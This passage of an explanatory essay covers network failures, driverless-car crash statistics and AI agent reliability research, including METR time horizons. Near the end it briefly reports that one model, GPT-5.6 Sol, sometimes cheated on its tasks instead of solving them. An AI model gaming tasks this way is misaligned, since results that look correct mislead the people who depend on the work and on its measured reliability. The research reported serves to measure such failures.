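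Senders typically waited twice the average delay for an acknowledgement before resending a packet. Jacobson calculated that this worked only up to about 30% of the network's capacity, and that at 75% the delay could vary sixteenfold. He designed a timer that allowed for this variation and waited longer after each failed attempt. With a good timer, a missing acknowledgement nearly always meant that a packet had been lost. Packets were rarely damaged in transit, so the cause was nearly always congestion, and senders could treat a loss as a signal to slow down.

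The rest of his method controls the window, which is the number of packets a sender may have in transit at once:

1. In slow start, the sender begins with a window of one packet and adds one for each acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles with every round trip.
2. When a packet is lost, the sender records half the current window as a threshold and goes back to one packet. This halving is the multiplicative decrease.
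3. The window doubles again until it reaches the threshold, then grows by only one packet per round trip. This is the additive increase.

Suppose that a path can hold 23 packets. Leaving out the time spent waiting for timers, the window changes like this:

| Round trips | Window | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Doubles until the path overflows |
| 7–11 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Restarts and climbs quickly to half of 32 |
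| 12–19 | 17, 18, 19 … 24 | Adds one at a time until the path overflows |
| 20–24 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 | Restarts and climbs quickly to half of 24 |

The sender has no direct measure of the path's capacity, so it repeatedly raises its sending rate until it detects congestion, then lowers it. It has to cut the rate sharply because queues on an overloaded network grow exponentially. It raises the rate slowly because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

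Jacobson tested the method on four pairs of computers sharing one link. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent were repeats, and only 75% of the link's capacity carried useful data. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the senders used almost the whole link.

He had described slow start to internet engineers by February 1987, four months after the first collapse. The new code went into Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. Several computer makers based their own systems on that version, so a few suppliers could pass the repair on to many users. Users also had a reason to want the repair, because it could speed up their own transfers. In another test, a computer without slow start transferred 7 kilobytes a second, while one with it would have averaged 19 over a minute.

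According to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, the solution is still in use. Engineers have since added to it. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes a 1994 method, TCP Vegas, that treats growing delay as a warning of congestion, before any packet is lost.

### The Morris worm and CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He released it from a computer at MIT at about 8:30 p.m., according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). The GAO, Congress's auditor, put the first reports at 9 p.m. in its investigation, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). By early the next morning the worm had reached most of the major US research centres.

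The worm got into computers through a debugging feature in a mail program and a flaw in a program that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords and used links that let users move between computers without a password. It kept copying itself and slowed the machines down, but it did not destroy files. Experts at Berkeley and other universities had published repairs for both programs by late on 3 November, and most sites were free of the worm by the next evening.

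Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly began with an estimate that it had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost $100,000 to $10 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time.

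During the attack, users did not know whom to tell or which repairs to trust, and sites that disconnected also cut themselves off from advice. In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. It began with five people at its centre and more than 100 specialists on call. Like the Manchester boiler association, it had no power to enforce its advice.

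Many sites were slow to install repairs. More than a month after the worm, several suppliers had reportedly still not provided them. One supplier said a single flaw could require about 12 patches, because the company sold several kinds of computer running several versions of Unix. Managing a site was often a part-time job, and some managers feared that an update would introduce new errors.

When a repair was published, attackers also learned where the flaw was. In October 1988, Berkeley released a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Over the next two months, intruders used that flaw to enter several sites. One victim, the research company Mitre, had patched many of its computers but not the one the intruders found.

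Attackers also make a record of past reliability less useful. The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble past use. If a mail program or an AI agent fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker who finds that input can cause the failure every time.

### False routes

The internet now consists of nearly 80,000 separately run networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcements on. The system they use, the Border Gateway Protocol, was designed without any way to check whether an announcement is true.

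On 25 April 1997 a router at a small American provider, known as network number 7007, announced that a large share of the internet's addresses belonged to its network. It had split them into small blocks, and routers follow the route for the smallest block that contains an address. Traffic from many networks therefore went to the provider, which could not deliver it. Engineers disconnected the router, but other networks kept passing the false routes to one another, much as the IMPs had done in 1980, and some had trouble for hours.

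The main repair lets the holder of an address block publish a cryptographically signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks check announcements against these records and reject those that don't match. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) dates the standard to 2012, 15 years after the incident.

Signing began slowly. In September 2015, records covered 6% of addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, according to the Internet Society (2015). They first covered a majority of IPv4 routes in 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (May 2024). By February 2026 they covered 60.3%, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

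The latest count is lower, at 55%. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), posted to a mailing list of RIPE, a forum for network operators, shows that 595,484 of the 1,083,516 IPv4 routes seen from a router in Japan on 17 October 2026 had valid records. The same series had shown 60% in February. The number of valid routes also fell, so growth in the total does not explain the drop. The October data may be faulty, because Chinese networks had signed most of their routes since February, which should have raised the count. *RPKI won't stop your route being hijacked*, a blog post by the network company Everywan, quotes a count of 70% in August for IPv4 and IPv6 combined.

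China's progress suggests that organisation was a bigger obstacle than technology. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the share of Chinese routes that were signed rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry began publishing records for the large internet providers. One record grew to almost 20,000 entries.

A signed record protects a route only if other networks check it. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection. The checks still limit the damage, because many of the largest networks make them. Kentik found that routes that fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

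An attacker can also get past the check by announcing a false path that ends at the rightful network. Networks can sign the whole path, but the protection fails if a single network on it doesn't use the method. A newer system lets networks declare which providers they use, so others can spot impossible paths. It became available in December 2025, and Servillo and colleagues counted only 1,314 such declarations.

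### Why some repairs took decades

Engineers could identify and remove the causes of the 1980 and 1986 faults. The slow start repair kept working because congestion does not adapt to it, but removing the flaws that the Morris worm used did not stop later attackers from finding others.

The false routes of 1997 were also an accident with a clear immediate cause, but the repair is still incomplete after 29 years. The number of organisations that had to act seems to explain this better than attackers do. Congestion control required changes on thousands of computers, but a few suppliers could make most of the changes, and each user benefited immediately. A network operator that checks routes pays for the checking, while much of the benefit goes to others.

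Congress dealt with the same problem in freight-train air brakes by setting one deadline for every railroad, but no legislature governs every network on the internet. Servillo and colleagues see some promise in national strategies and European rules, though they find enforcement uneven.

Accidents also still happen. In May 2025 a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a malformed routing message. Some routers discarded the faulty part, others passed it on, and one manufacturer's routers reset their connections when they received it. The disturbance produced more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and interrupted connections at companies including Starlink and Disney. The manufacturer has since changed its software. Servillo and colleagues note that such accidents are often hard to tell from attacks, and accept that they may be overstating the risk.

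### Harm to patients

The early failures mostly caused financial losses and interrupted service. The danger grew as hospitals and other essential services came to depend on networked computers. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. They used ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

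A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, so the patient might have died even without it. Deaths like this are hard to count because cyberattacks usually harm patients by delaying care when they are already ill.

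## Driverless cars: an AI system measured in injuries per mile

A driverless car relies on neural networks, so the usual methods for approving critical software fit it poorly. But human drivers crash often, and governments keep records of crashes and miles driven. Researchers can therefore judge driverless cars as Adams judged railways, by the harm they do relative to how much they are used. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Two of its competitors gave up after serious crashes.

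### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, much as AECL had left protective hardware out of the Therac-25. The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving division two years later, according to NBC Bay Area.

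Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran taxis with nobody at the wheel. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a crash, but here it probably made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

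Cruise already had a poor record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco, counting even very minor crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had about 14 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 59 under one permit and 64 under another. The samples were small, at about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but a difference that large suggests that one company's safety record is a poor guide to another's.

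### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's researchers led the main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports. They built the human benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash in the categories they studied, whoever was at fault.

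The study counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

The study sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions involving a reported injury than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

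Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts in the table are reconstructed from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
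| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last row may change. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

The reductions differ by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 93 crashes that injured pedestrians, but they were in 7. They were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, instead of the expected 65. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, of which 88 caused injuries instead of the expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an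 injury or deployed an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

### Outside analyses

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports on automated cars from mid-2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and discarding cases such as scrapes in parking garages and crashes with a human driving left 736. The researchers read the descriptions of these and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

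Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The result varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by about half to allow for unreported injury crashes, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in Phoenix but little of it in San Francisco. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo concentrated on the busier streets where its cars drive. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable, but it has a large effect on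 the result. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark and 47% lower than the IIHS figure.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

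### Objections to the comparison

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. The comparison partly addresses this by leaving freeways out of the human figures. But in the IIHS sample, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to be less severe, whoever is driving. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the results don't cover driving in snow. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

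Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries, but the true share may vary between cities. It doesn't correct its figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes in those categories would make its cars look worse than they are compared with human drivers.

**Empty cars.** A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. Empty cars therefore explain some of the fall in injuries, but not the similar fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

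Waymo chose the methods and supplies the mileage for its own safety studies. The company says that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study is stronger evidence because its researchers classified the crashes themselves, though they still had to use Waymo's mileage. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

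The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is the right benchmark for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but as Teoh and colleagues point out, a car that beats it is not necessarily "safe".

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Americans had about 1.26 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. By the rule of three, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher is

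3 / (1.26 / 100 million) ≈ 240 million miles

Waymo has driven further than that, but people have died in at least three crashes involving its driverless cars:

- In January 2025 a speeding driver ran into several vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
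- In August 2026 a vehicle in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo car started the crash. If we count only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused, the total appears to be zero, and the upper bound on the death rate after 271.3 million miles is 1.1 per 100 million miles. That bound is slightly below the human rate, but the comparison is unfair because the human rate includes every death, whoever caused it.

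A fairer comparison counts every fatal crash that involved a car from either group. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on comparable streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.26 partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. They were in two, both listed above, but chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 5% standard, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

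Injury rates can be compared sooner than death rates because injury crashes are much more common. At human rates, 271.3 million miles would produce about 1,000 injury crashes but only three or four deaths. If Waymo had driven its first 800,000 miles without an injury crash, that would have been enough to show that its injury-crash rate was no higher than its human benchmark.

The fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, especially because Waymo's cars keep to speed limits and never drive drunk. But it doesn't rule out a rare, severe failure. Every car runs similar software, so one bad update could make many of them fail in the same way, a risk that human drivers don't share. Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, some of which are no longer in use. The company says that separating them would leave too few miles for reliable statistics on each.

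### Recalls and investigations

Some of Waymo's faults barely affect injury rates. For example, its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. By mid-January 2026 one school district had counted 24 alleged violations, according to The Independent's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap*. Humanoid Liability, a website on legal responsibility for robots, reports that Waymo recalled its software over the problem in December 2025. Such a recall usually means a software update, so the company can repair every car without taking it to a garage.

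On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said that the child ran into the road and that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation. Its summary mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, so a careful human driver might have gone more slowly.

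Freeways have caused more persistent trouble. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, California called Waymo's taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from state freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

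Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one for how they handle intersections where police direct traffic by hand, so the earlier recall had evidently not solved the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its cars, though The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries, and it was still working on a repair.

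The injury figures cover surface streets, so these incidents don't contradict them. But the incidents do show that performing well on city streets doesn't guarantee the same on freeways. Regulators also acted before a fault had killed anyone. California could take the cars off its freeways at once, whereas the Board of Trade had spent more than a decade before Armagh advising British railways to fit better brakes.

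### What made the measurement possible

Waymo's taxis operate in limited areas, so researchers can compare them with people driving on the same kinds of street in the same cities. They estimate the human crash rate from police reports and government traffic estimates. Most of the work AI agents do has no comparable human baseline. Companies also have to report their crashes, under a rule California introduced in 2014 for those testing automated cars and a national rule NHTSA imposed in 2021.

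At first the national rule covered almost any contact, so the IIHS researchers had to discard many trivial incidents. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage, bringing it closer to the one for police reports. This makes later comparisons easier, but an analyst who overlooked the change could mistake a drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

The largest gap in the data is exposure, as it was for steamboats and boilers. No national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive, so the IIHS could calculate a rate per mile only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that files reports. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers but crash ten times as often. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies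 report their mileage by month and location, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

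## AI agents in 2026: what is known about how often they fail

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer. Companies use agents to write software, manage databases and answer customers. Researchers can't judge agents the way they judge driverless cars, because there is rarely a human failure rate to compare with and nobody publishes how many tasks agents attempt. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers give an agent a fixed set of tasks and count its failures. Researchers then know exactly how many tasks the agent attempted, but the results may not apply to other tasks.

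### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They argued that an average success rate leaves out much of what users need to know. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, users can learn not to give it those tasks, which makes it easier to work with than an agent that fails at a random tenth.

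The Princeton researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The Princeton group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that sometimes failed.

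They scored the results on twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Metrics | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | 3 | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success |
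| Safety | 2 | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

A task solved in 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one solved in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. A task solved in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task solved in none, because the agent is consistent either way. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks. (With only five runs the measure is slightly generous. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, not 0.)

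A score of 0.36 can be fair for an agent that usually succeeds, because some uses require it to succeed every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once in five runs 99.97% of the time, but in all five only 33% of the time. One success is enough for someone who can try again and recognise a good answer, but not for a company that lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised.

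### Small gains in reliability, larger gains in safety

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. These models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The dashboard does not yet cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

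The gains look small partly because of how the researchers built the overall score. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score is not a probability, and an agent can earn points for failing consistently. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, compared with 0.85 for the most accurate. A new model can therefore be much more useful than an older one without scoring much higher.

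The overall score also leaves out safety, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare but severe failures. Safety is one of the areas that improved most, and Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations in recent models. On the dashboard, the worst agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks and the best in 1%. The most common violation in the customer service tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

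Consistency is still a weakness. The highest outcome consistency on the dashboard is 0.87. An agent would get that score if, on about a fifth of the tasks, one run in five ended differently from the others, and all five runs agreed on the rest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

The agents coped well with failing tools but were more sensitive to wording. They kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy when the instructions were reworded but meant the same thing.

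Agents have become better calibrated, which means their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. But an agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone find the tasks it failed. Confidence helps find failures only if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. The most accurate agent on the dashboard did poorly on this measure. Across pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

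These tests are too small to measure rare failures. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs. Even if an agent committed no serious violation in any of them, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43, by the rule of three. The real upper bound is higher, because attempts at the same task are not independent. Another AI model judged the violations, and it may have made mistakes.

Flaws in the tests can make agents look better or worse than they are. The Princeton group found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stored file or from websites that had copied them, which would inflate their accuracy, so the group blocked both for the final version. Wrong answer keys make agents look worse, because an agent that is confident and correct gets marked as overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, nearly all the agents scored as more predictable.

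### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a human expert takes. The agent is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it will probably succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

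METR has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it could not get valid times, it used an expert's estimate, which was the case for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each agent attempts every task about six times. METR then fits a curve of the form

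ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours may succeed every time at some 2-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with that last group.

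Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces figures from METR's data file for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
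| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. METR estimates that the longest 50% horizon has since doubled about every 129 days, and the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

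Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements using a new test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

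For the update, METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade automatically. It asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this, though. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but this time it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

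The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

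Cheating is a larger problem for some models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks instead of solving them. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. For someone who needs the work done properly, a cheating run is a failure, and it may be worse than an obvious one because the result looks correct.

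### Estimating the 99% horizon

Many uses of agents need a success rate well above 80%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and reliable human times for very short tasks are hard to get. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more, because even a perfect agent would succeed at only 99% if errors in the test made 1% of the tasks impossible.

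Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. This works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and failing at any step spoils the whole. With a 95% chance of getting each step right, an agent gets through 20 steps only 36% of the time.

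Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives the 99% horizon:

t = H × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ H / 69

For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 14 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during the task:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. The fuel pump described earlier has a k of 1.5, so it becomes more likely to fail with use. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that this result had convinced him his original assumption was probably wrong.

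With the same 50% horizon, a lower k means that the agent does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. These are the longest tasks that an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could complete at each success rate:

| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 65 minutes | 42 minutes |
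| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 50 seconds |

METR's published horizons fit the lower values of k better. Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For the six models above, it is between a tenth and a quarter. This check is rough because both horizons come from METR's fitted curve, not directly from the results.

All the 99% figures in the table are extrapolations, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for the other seven. The two types of curve nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that if the true failure rate on easy tasks were around 1 in 10,000, it would take more than 10,000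 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, which is another reason to doubt any exact 99% horizon. Within that range, a small error in the estimated success rate could move the horizon by many minutes, so the difference between 14 minutes and 2 minutes may be a poor guide to what an agent can do. The finding also makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

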